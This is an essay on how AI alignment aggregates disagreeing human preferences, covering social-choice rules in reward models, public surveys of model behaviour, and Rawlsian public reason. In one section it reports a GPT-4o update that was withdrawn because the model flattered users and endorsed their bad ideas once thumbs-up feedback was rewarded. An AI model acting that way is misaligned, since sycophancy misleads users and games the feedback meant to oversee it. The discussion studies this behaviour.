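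They also identify the kind of compromise. Under ideal conditions, training ranks answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's Borda score is the total share of raters who prefer it to each of its rivals. The proof is short. At the minimum, a small change in r(a) makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative is zero:

Σ p(a, b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), summing over every b other than a.

The left side is a's Borda score. If we add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, for a compared with itself, the right side becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)) and the sum is over all answers b. The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

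In their survey of this field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on rating tournament results. The ideal conditions are unlimited data, evenly spread comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. Sometimes the best scores would be infinite, so developers add a penalty for large scores. This doesn't change the ranking, because the penalty only adds another increasing term to f.

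### One request, three answers

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to Ana's request: the full explicit story (F), a toned-down story (T) and a refusal (R). Fifty-five annotators rank the answers F, T, R, and 45 rank them T, R, F.

| | Preferred to F | Preferred to T | Preferred to R | Borda score | Majority contests won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | 55 | 55 | 110 | 2 | 0 |
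| T | 45 | – | 100 | 145 | 1 | 0.53 |
| R | 45 | 0 | – | 45 | 0 | −0.99 |

The explicit story beats each of the other two by 55 to 45, but the reward model scores the toned-down story higher. No set of three scores can reproduce all three comparisons exactly, so fitting the model spreads the error across them. The fitted model predicts that 63% of annotators prefer the toned-down story to the explicit one, when only 45% do.

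Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest lead in score into near-certainty. In the standard set-up, an answer's probability after training is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If all three answers start out equally likely, the model tones the story down 55% of the time when β is 1 and 93% of the time when β is 5.

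Now suppose the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's votes as noise. Training then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and F comes first. What the model may write has changed because of how the developer cleaned the data, even though the annotators' opinions are the same.

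Each result has a reasonable defence. The Borda count favours widely acceptable answers, and nobody ranks T last, while 45 people prefer a refusal to F. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. The refusal, R, is also nobody's first choice, yet including it changes the Borda winner. If the developer had left R out, F would have beaten T by 55 to 45 under either rule. Arrow's independence condition forbids this dependence on other options, which gives some power to whoever chooses the answers for comparison.

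Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also gives annotators a reason to lie. If 36 of the 55 who favour F pretend to like T least, T's score falls to 109 and F wins with 110. Park and colleagues propose payments meant to remove this kind of incentive.

### Near-copies and shared scores

A language model can easily produce many rewordings of the same answer. Suppose annotators compare F and R with nine versions of T, and split evenly between any two of those versions. F still wins 55% of its comparisons on average. Each version of T wins 45% against F, 100% against R and 50% against each of the other eight versions, for an average of 54.5%. F, the explicit story, now ranks first because the comparison included so many versions of T, its main rival.

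Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness. Under a method that is robust to clones, near-copies would get nearly equal scores, and adding a copy would barely change any other score. Their method weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other candidate. Nine rewordings of an answer would then split roughly the weight that one had before. Somebody still has to decide what counts as close, because two stories that differ by a single explicit sentence can be nearly identical in wording but completely different to Ben.

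Real reward models depart from the ideal in another way, because they score every answer with the same set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score an answer by adding up its weighted features. It proves that standard training can lead such a model to rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. For example, all 100 annotators prefer T to R, but the model might score R, the refusal, higher if many comparisons on other prompts taught it to penalize sexual content heavily. The proof shows that this failure is possible but doesn't establish how common it is. Ge and colleagues also construct a rule, based on Copeland's, that respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking whenever the model can represent one.

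### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons of its answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares the majority a little annoyance but could leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college.

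If 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 20, the average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but the grant loses the vote by four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit, because very different strengths of feeling can produce the same choices.

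Theorists measure the possible damage as distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by what a method achieves in the worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that annotators make noisy choices, and use a number η for how closely the choices follow their preferences. A higher η can increase distortion because consistent choices hide how strong a preference is. A noisy annotator with a weak preference often picks the answer they like less, while a very consistent annotator makes the same choice whether the preference is weak or strong. For large η, ordinary reward-model training has a distortion of at least about η. If training must also keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does, the distortion can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on which pairs annotators see.

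No method that relies on these comparisons can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves that guarantee by training without scores. It treats training as a game between two models, each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's, and looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In the example with 23 voters, this strategy is to give B about 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. If one answer beats every rival, the strategy always gives that answer. Ana would get the explicit story every time and the 45 people who rank it last would get nothing, so a good guarantee about average benefit doesn't ensure a compromise.

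Developers could also ask each annotator for two comparisons instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, this gives developers enough information to pursue goals other than the average. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose recording disagreement by training the reward model to learn a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell only from 68.2% to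 66.2%. This caution is useful when one side of a disagreement is worried about real danger. With explicit fiction, it would favour the objectors, because it would count against F simply for dividing people.

### Adding benefits or multiplying them

If a developer did know how much each answer benefits each person, it could choose the answer with the highest total benefit. It could also choose the answer that is best for whoever does worst, a rule called maximin and associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Or it could choose the answer with the highest Nash product, which is the benefits multiplied together. (This rule is largely unrelated to Nash learning, though both are named after the mathematician John Nash.) The product favours even distributions, since benefits of 2 and 2 give a higher product than 3 and 1, but it still gives some weight to large gains.

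The table applies all three rules to invented benefits for the 100 annotators. The geometric mean is the 100th root of the product, so both rank the answers in the same order.

| | Benefit to each of the 55 | Benefit to each of the 45 | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 1 | 5.95 | 3.55 | 1 |
| T | 4 | 6 | 4.90 | 4.80 | 4 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 1.90 | 1.64 | 1 |

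The sum picks the explicit story, and the other two rules pick the toned-down one. The Nash product also avoids the problem with units that Peitler and Schlag found. Doubling all of one person's numbers doubles the product for every answer, so the ranking stays the same whether people count in dollars or hours.

The result depends heavily on what counts as no benefit. In Nash's theory of bargaining, people measure their gains from what happens if they fail to agree, and nobody accepts less than that. If the assistant refuses by default, Ben can block an explicit story because it leaves him worse off, whereas Ana can block a refusal if the assistant writes the story by default. The product of their gains therefore doesn't settle who starts with the right, which was also the problem with willingness to pay.

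Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule people find more natural in *Intuitions of Compromise*. They asked American adults on Mechanical Turk to advise a local health department on the "best compromise" between three proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one scenario, the first proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by 51 dollars for one group and 1 dollar for each of the others. The second cut it by 1, 101 and 101 dollars for the three groups, and the third cut it by 51 dollars for everyone. The second proposal has the largest sum, 203 dollars compared with 153 for the third, but the third has by far the largest product.

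There were 102 participants in each of four conditions, which differed in the charts people saw. In each condition, the researchers collected 216 responses to scenarios in which the sum and the product favoured different proposals.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
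| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Support for the product was highest among people who saw the area chart, even though that chart makes the proposal with the largest sum look biggest. People also preferred the proposal with the largest product to the one selected by maximin, and to the one selected by a sum with a deduction for inequality. The answers given without charts are less reliable, because even when the same proposal had both the largest product and the largest sum, only 56 of 132 responses picked it.

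The wording probably favored the product, since "compromise" suggests that everyone should get something. Every proposal also benefited every group, whereas in a dispute about erotica, some people regard the permission itself as a loss. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike trading one group's benefit for a larger total, but weaker evidence about what they would say when someone has to lose.

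### How averaging can shut out a minority

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed turning such choices into a policy. They would estimate how much weight each person gives to features of a crash, such as the ages of the people involved, then average the weights across everyone and have the car apply the average.

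Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined this proposal with a mathematical model. They assumed a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group holding the same views, and calculated how often the minority gets its way when the two disagree. In this model, the minority's share of wins is always smaller than its share of the population, because where the groups' weights point in opposite directions, they cancel out and leave mostly the majority's. The minority also wins less often when the groups agree on fewer cases. A 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes if the groups agree on half of all cases, about 13% if they agree on one in six, and 4% if they agree on one in 18.

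The minority can do worse when the groups don't report their weights honestly. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own weights in the opposite direction until the average matches what it really wants. If the two groups settle on reports that neither would gain by changing, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, such a stable outcome exists whenever the groups agree on more than about 14% of cases.

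These results come from a simplified model rather than from observing voters, and reward models do not average people's weights in this way, so the percentages don't apply to chatbots. The warning still applies, because a procedure that gives every person equal weight can leave a minority with almost no influence.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives to averaging people's weights. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's reason to lie, but in their model the majority then always wins. Picking one person at random and following that person's views also removes the reason to lie, and would let a 30% minority prevail in 30% of disputes. The objection is that it leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile deeply conflicting values, and also want people to have ways to debate those values.

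### Separate models for separate groups

A developer can also stop looking for one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort annotators into groups by their preferences and train a reward model for each group. The assistant could then show several answers, draw one at random in proportion to the groups' sizes, or use the reward model that best fits the user. If it matched reward models to users, the 55 would get the explicit story and the 45 the toned-down one, so everybody would get their first choice. Halpern and colleagues mention a risk that such systems reinforce what each user already believes, and some researchers want limits on how far the systems go.

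Like separate settings, this wouldn't satisfy Ben, who wants the assistant to refuse other people's requests too. You can't tell from a ranking of F, T and R whether an annotator's preference is about what other people read, like Ben's, or about what they read themselves. These two kinds of preference can conflict, as the economist Amartya Sen proved: respecting unanimous preferences can be incompatible with letting people decide their own private affairs.

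## What surveys of the public have shown about model behaviour

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people how its models should answer requests similar to Ana's. One prompt, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, asks for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini and says explicit language is fine. The participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third were in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

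OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey in which each participant ranked four answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI picked prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and had models write answers that reflected different opinions about the best reply. Participants never read OpenAI's Model Spec. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

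An average of 80% is compatible with a serious dispute about erotica. If people agreed with the model 84% of the time on nine other topics and 44% of the time on erotica, the average would still be 80%. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, as it did in a later study, a model that ranked them at random would score 50%. OpenAI had also already trained the model on data about human preferences, and it acknowledges that this probably affected how the model read the rules. The model may have favoured popular answers where the rules gave little guidance, so the figure could overstate how well the rules match what people want.

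### What OpenAI changed and what it left alone

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model analysed the rankings and explanations, suggested new wording, and tested whether it brought the Model Spec closer to participants' choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the importance participants would place on recognising indirect signs that a user was suicidal. But OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

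One change it adopted concerned political content. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces both versions. Both forbid content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The change made it clearer that a model may write a speech for a named candidate, but it gave users little they didn't already have.

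Many participants wanted models to tailor political content more closely to its audience, and a large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not adopt either proposal. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also describes both decisions. OpenAI rejected the first proposal because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* forbid messages aimed at individuals or segments of voters, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. OpenAI accepted the second proposal in principle but wanted to do more research and product work first. Two months later it announced an adult mode, which it has since put on hold.

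Part of OpenAI's explanation was that participants had judged each prompt in isolation. They had not considered how allowing erotica might affect children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot, and nobody can tell from one tailored message how millions of them might affect an election. This is a good reason not to decide what to permit from rankings alone, but it applies equally to the rankings that matched the Model Spec, which OpenAI reported as broad agreement with its rules.

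OpenAI also said it would be less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy of authority. The ban on erotica ranks near the top. The public's views therefore had the least influence on rules that decide whether a model may do something at all, and the most on defaults that people could already change.

### Asking people for their reasons

A ranking shows that someone prefers the toned-down story to the explicit one, but not whether they find explicit writing immoral, dislike the style or worry about children. OpenAI had also collected ratings that could help explain these preferences. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each participant rated six criteria, such as presenting arguments on both sides, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) removed unclear and irrelevant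 entries and published the remaining 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

They then used the criteria to score answers. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4),

and the total is divided by the highest total any answer could reach. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8. If one person writes a criterion and gives it 10, it contributes 10, because only its author could rate it. The fourth root thus lets one person with a strong opinion outweigh 16 people with a mild one. Ratings record strength of feeling without favouring the rich, but a 10 costs nothing, so people have little reason not to exaggerate.

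Averaging can also hide a dispute. If eight people give 10 to a criterion that the story should be explicit and eight others give it −10, the average is 0 and the criterion has no effect on the score, as if nobody cared about it.

The criteria for a single prompt often conflict. One prompt was a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to keep to economics and leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Others wanted Islamic context explaining why people accept the practice, or a discussion of patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each prompt of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. The list for this prompt includes a neutral tone, cited evidence, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but omits both the Islamic context and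 the request to avoid commentary. They acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

To test the scores, they recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. Each person ranked three answers to every prompt they saw from a set of 140. When two answers had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

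No score could have predicted close to 100% of the raters' choices, because the raters disagreed with one another. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a score that always predicts A will be right about 60% of them, and no score can do better. Two raters picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

| Raters who prefer the more popular answer | Best possible accuracy in predicting one rater | Chance that two raters agree |
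|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

An accuracy of 60% is the best possible when raters split 60 to 40 but poor when they split 90 to 10, so Hitzig and colleagues plot their result against how often raters agreed with each other.

The scores were better at predicting the group's combined ranking, which the researchers calculated by averaging each answer's position, similar to a Borda count. The scores matched that ranking on about 75% of pairs, but on only 61% for answers from the original study, even though participants had seen those answers before writing their criteria. The two figures are hard to compare because the original answers differed more widely, but the 61% figure is a reason not to treat the criteria as a full account of what people wanted.

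### "By default" and "if requested"

OpenAI chose the prompts in its study and most of the criteria that people rated. The survey behind PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, was more open-ended. It asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries to describe in two to five sentences how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the replies by the values mentioned in them.

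Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Even on truthfulness, people wanted different things. Some asked for cited sources or expert consensus, while others wanted facts that experts and polite society would rather avoid. Respondents took opposite sides on some questions.

| | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
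| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Seeking a relationship with the user | 43 | 2 | 15 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

These numbers count only people who raised the subject themselves. Someone who wrote nothing about relationships might want an AI partner, object to one or never have thought about it, so the third row doesn't show that 43 out of every 60 people would permit one. The replies were also short, averaging 40 words, and hard to classify. When a second researcher independently coded a tenth of them, the two coders' agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

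People also attached conditions to their rules, which is the more useful finding for a developer. One respondent wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". This person objects to AI sounding human by default but accepts it when a user asks for it. Given a warm answer and a formal one, they would presumably choose the formal one, and a reward model trained on that choice could learn to favour formal answers even when users had asked for warmth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found similar conditions on abusive language. Some respondents wanted guardrails that users could override after a warning, and some complained that systems had flagged fiction the respondents had written.

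The survey question may have encouraged such answers, because it asked how the AI should adapt to different contexts and gave storytelling as an example. But many respondents could evidently distinguish easily between what a model does unprompted and what it may do when asked. Others wrote rules without exceptions, including that AI should "never refuse to discuss a certain topic". A developer can satisfy the first group by changing a default, but someone who wants no refusals and someone who wants no erotica will still disagree about whether the model may write erotica when asked.

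### When users reward what they don't want

PRISM's participants also talked to models and rated their answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what 1,396 of them said mattered to them with what they rewarded in their ratings of more than 29,000 answers. OpenAI had already seen how far the two can differ when, in April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

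OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their anger, doubts and bad ideas. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI released the update because trials with a small number of users had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

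Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear from the episode how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up ratings. But the episode fits a known weakness of training on human feedback, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention among their criticisms of the method. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a compliment is approving one answer, and may still object to an assistant that compliments everyone whatever they say. Similarly, a user's approval of an affectionate message from an AI romantic partner is evidence that they enjoyed it, but only weak evidence that they would endorse six months of such messages.

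### Constitutions from public input

A developer can also ask people for principles directly, as Anthropic did in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. This builds on Constitutional AI, a method in which the model uses a written list of principles to criticise its own answers and to judge which of two answers is better, so the developer needs fewer human raters. For the collective version, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic then compared a model trained on the public's list with one trained on Anthropic's own list.

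*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the public's model performed as well or better, an encouraging result for anyone who fears that public involvement makes models worse. The paper also argues that written principles are easier for the public to debate than the unexplained choices of crowdworkers. The model's performance doesn't show that the public's principles could settle a dispute, because Anthropic favoured statements that had support across groups with different opinions. This procedure finds what people agree on and tends to leave out the questions that divide them.

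*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) draws principles from people's written reasons and gives an example of why their choices alone are not enough. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and one model asks for a translation into English while another politely asks what the words mean. An annotator preferred the second, longer answer because they found the first dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude instead that people like detail.

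Their method has a language model rewrite such reasons as general principles, then groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps the highest-scoring summaries. They combined five principles obtained this way with five drawn from the PRISM statements, and compared this set with ten principles that a model had inferred from choices alone.

Of 51 people who saw both constitutions in full, 41 preferred the one based on reasons and statements for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated individual principles without knowing which constitution each came from. They did not agree significantly more with either set, and they rated the less popular constitution's principles slightly higher on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. The less popular constitution was also a fairly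 weak alternative, since it was mostly about style and had little on safety or ethics.

If 80% of people approve of a constitution that includes a rule on a contested behaviour, such as writing explicit fiction, many of them may like its other rules but dislike that one. Bell and colleagues present their list of principles as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify. They don't claim public consent for it, because their scoring method selected principles that those people had never seen.

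### Letting people deliberate first

Quick answers may change once people have heard from those who disagree. OpenAI concluded that participants needed more context and more time to deliberate. In a 2024 experiment, Google DeepMind researchers had small groups in Britain write down their opinions on political questions. A language model called the Habermas Machine drafted a statement for each group and revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The questions were about public policy, so the experiment supports the method but doesn't show what such groups would decide about erotica or AI companions.

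Deliberation takes time, which limits how many people can join in. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate in people's place, each starting from its user's stated views. This could include far more people, but an agent might change its position in response to an argument that wouldn't persuade its user. If deliberation is meant partly to help people accept decisions that go against them, they probably have to take part themselves.

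Discussion will not settle every disagreement. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, and having citizens keep revising it. In their computer simulations, the process withstood bad faith from half of the citizens, provided that three quarters of the deliberative body meant well. Simulations can test whether a procedure is easy to sabotage, but not whether real citizens would consider it fair. The model would also still have to give Ana an answer if the provision on explicit fiction were marked as contested.

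### Asking about permission itself

The people who gave the rankings described here were not asked directly what a model may do for someone else. Ana may rank the explicit story first and still think a model should check a user's age before writing one. Researchers could ask separately which answer people would want if they had made the request, whether the model may give the explicit answer to another adult who asks for it, and whether it should ever give that answer unasked. The second question would measure support for letting the model give explicit answers to adults who ask.

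A large share of OpenAI's participants supported AI models producing erotica, so a developer can't say that hardly anyone wants it. Hitzig and colleagues scored several versions of GPT-5 against the public's criteria, and an internal version that complied more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. That result counts against the claim that people simply want fewer restrictions.

Even a clear majority for the permission would not give the minority a reason to accept it. Participants' written explanations may be more useful than the totals. Ana can check the objection that children will get hold of explicit stories and perhaps answer it, for example with better age controls, but she can do much less with an objection based on a religious teaching she doesn't share.

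## Public reason: rules that reasonable people can accept

Ana isn't persuaded by an argument from a religion she doesn't share, and Ben rejects her view that sexual fiction does people good. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that disagreements like theirs are permanent in any free society. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he traced them to the burdens of judgement, his name for the ordinary difficulties that lead honest and careful people to different conclusions. Evidence is often incomplete, as it is on the effects of explicit chats. People who agree on which considerations matter can still weigh them differently. Words such as "harm" are vague in borderline cases, and people's life experience affects how they apply them.

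A person can therefore be wrong about sexual morality without being stupid, selfish or dishonest. If Ana proposes a rule that binds everyone, she can't expect Ben to accept it on the grounds that her view of sex is true, even if it is. He has no more reason to defer to her than she has to defer to him. Gabriel argues that an AI developer who had somehow found the true moral theory would still have no reliable way to persuade everyone else of it, and that building it into powerful systems could become a form of domination.

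Rawls's alternative starts from reciprocity, which means that people propose terms they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, and keep to those terms as long as others do. Ben couldn't ask every assistant to follow his church's teaching on sex unless he was also willing to live by another church's teaching when its members were in charge.

Rawls hoped that people could reach an overlapping consensus, in which each person accepts the same rule for reasons drawn from their own outlook. Suppose the rule is that assistants may write explicit fiction for adults after checking the user's age. Ana might accept it because she values freedom, a parent because the check protects children, and Ben because his faith teaches that forced virtue means little. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side accepts only because it lacks the power to impose its own rule. A truce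 would end if Ben's side grew stronger, but in an overlapping consensus he would still have his reasons to keep the rule.

### Shared reasons and separate reasons

Justifying a rule publicly means showing each person subject to it that they have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept it. Rawls's successors disagree about whether everyone must share the same reason.

Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), argues for the consensus view, on which a public justification uses only ideas that reasonable citizens share, such as freedom, equality and fair opportunity. An adult's freedom to read and children's safety both qualify, but Ben's belief that explicit writing is sinful does not. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, borrows Quong's wording when he asks that people be able to accept AI systems "by reference to some common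 point of view".

Gerald Gaus defends the convergence view in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). Each person needs a sufficient reason to accept a rule, but Ana's can be secular and Ben's religious, and neither has to accept the other's reason. If Ben's faith gives him a strong enough reason to reject the rule, it isn't justified to him, whatever Ana thinks of his faith.

Quong objects that convergence invites insincerity. If Ana defends a rule to Ben by citing scripture she thinks is false, she is steering him rather than reasoning with him. A defender of Gaus can answer that Ana needn't cite anything, because it is enough that Ben has the reason. The defender can add that it would be odd to tell Ben a rule is justified to him while ignoring the convictions he cares about most.

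### Four options and three people

Gaus also describes a procedure for testing rules. Each person ranks the possible rules, along with the option of having no rule, by everything that person cares about. If anyone ranks a rule below having no rule, it is ineligible, because that person has more reason to live without it than under it. The remaining rules are eligible.

Suppose that Ana is the user, Cal is a parent worried about children, and Ben objects on religious grounds. They consider four options for explicit fiction:

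- B: a ban for all users.
- A: permission for adults, with an age check.
- F: permission for anyone who asks.
- N: no common rule, so that each developer, business and user does as they see fit and nobody has the standing to demand otherwise.

| | Ranking, best first | Rules preferred to N |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | F, A, N, B | F, A |
| Cal | A, B, N, F | A, B |
| Ben | B, A, N, F | B, A |

Ana rules out the ban, and Cal and Ben rule out free access. Permission with an age check is the only option that all three prefer to having no rule, so it is the only eligible rule, although only one of them ranks it first. A majority vote would also pick it, since it beats every other option by at least two to one.

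The two methods give different answers if Ben finds the age check less acceptable. Suppose he now ranks the options B, N, A, F, perhaps because he thinks a common rule would mean society approves of something sinful, whereas with no rule each service is responsible for its own choice. Permission with an age check still wins every majority contest, but Gaus's procedure eliminates it and leaves no common rule.

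Quong would look at why Ben changed his mind. Ben's reason is religious, so on the consensus view it can't defeat a rule based on adults' freedom and children's safety, and permission with an age check stands. That leaves Ben with a rule he has religious reasons to reject, while the convergence view lets him block a rule the other two want. If Ben had objected that age checks don't work, Quong too would have to take the objection seriously.

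Ben can't block a rule just by saying he dislikes it. Gaus asks how people would rank the options by their own standards after a fair amount of thought, and somebody has to judge what that ranking would be. Ben would also gain nothing from bluffing in the original example, because if he pretended to prefer no rule to the age check, he would get no rule, which he likes less.

People can gain by bluffing when several rules are eligible. Suppose the age check could use either an identity document or an estimate based on how the user writes, and all three people prefer both versions to no rule. If Cal prefers the document, he might falsely claim that the estimate is worse than no rule, which would leave the document as the only eligible version. If everyone is honest, both versions stay eligible and the procedure gives no way to choose between them. Gaus expected societies to settle such choices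 as they settle other conventions. A developer could instead hold a vote, limited to rules that everyone has reason to accept.

### What the presumption of liberty means for a developer

When no rule is justified, Gaus falls back on a presumption of liberty, under which people may do as they choose and anyone who wants to interfere has to justify doing so. This is fairly clear in ordinary life. For example, if no rule against reading explicit novels is justified, Ana may read them.

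With an AI model, it is less clear whose liberty is at stake. OpenAI might say that it is free to decide what its product does, as a novelist is free not to write sex scenes. It could then refuse Ana without giving a public reason. But if its rules work more like laws for the people who use its models, the liberty belongs to Ana and to businesses, and the company needs a justification for stopping them. (Whether a refusal interferes with anyone in the relevant sense is a separate dispute.)

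On the second reading, a developer would move the rule on explicit fiction from what the Model Spec calls the system level to a level that businesses and users can change. The model would still need a default, which could be to write a toned-down story. An adult-fiction service could then allow explicit writing.

This is a problem for Cal and Ben, who prefer having no common rule to free access. Across a whole market, these options differ because some developers would refuse to provide explicit fiction. Within a single model, letting users choose is almost the same as providing it to anyone who asks. One developer can't go without a rule in the way a society can, so the fallback that Gaus treats as neutral gives Ana most of what she wanted.

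### Gabriel's three ways to find fair principles

The example assumes that the developer already knows everyone's ranking. In his 2020 article, Gabriel discusses three ways developers might look for fair principles.

The first approach is to look for principles that people already share, and human rights are the leading candidate. People have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points, which makes them a plausible case of overlapping consensus. But Gabriel sees a trade-off. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but give limited guidance, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern what states owe to individuals, so someone would have to adapt them for AI. They offer strong grounds for refusing to sexualise a real person who hasn't agreed to it, but little guidance on Ana's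 two invented characters.

Another proposal is to govern AI by the principles people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose. He expects them to choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs public services.

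Gabriel's remaining proposal is to combine people's views by a fair method. He is doubtful about continuously adding up what people want, because of Arrow's theorem and because preferences are unreliable. He distinguishes this from a democratic version in which people discuss and vote on the principles and leave lower-level rules to others.

### Why "helpful, honest and harmless" may not be enough

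Many developers describe the aim of training as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, a formula that researchers at Anthropic popularised. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, presents an argument against resting there, which he developed with the philosopher Geoffrey Keeling. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems work in many settings and affect many people, whose claims on them can conflict.
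2. Developers owe the people whom a system affects a justification for how it behaves.
3. Those people hold different beliefs about value, so the justification can't depend on one contested set of beliefs.
4. Following users' intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, doesn't settle conflicting claims, and the usual case for these aims isn't addressed to everyone affected.
5. Principles that come from a fair process can meet this standard of justification.
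6. Developers should therefore align AI with principles that come from a fair process.

The dispute over Ana's story illustrates both complaints in the fourth step. A helpful model would write the story. A harmless model would write it only if Ben's offence doesn't count as harm, and the formula doesn't specify whether it does. Suppose the company decides that offence doesn't count, because its researchers find that users prefer the resulting assistant. That may be a good commercial reason, but it is the wrong kind of reason to give Ben, who wants to know why his objection should carry no weight.

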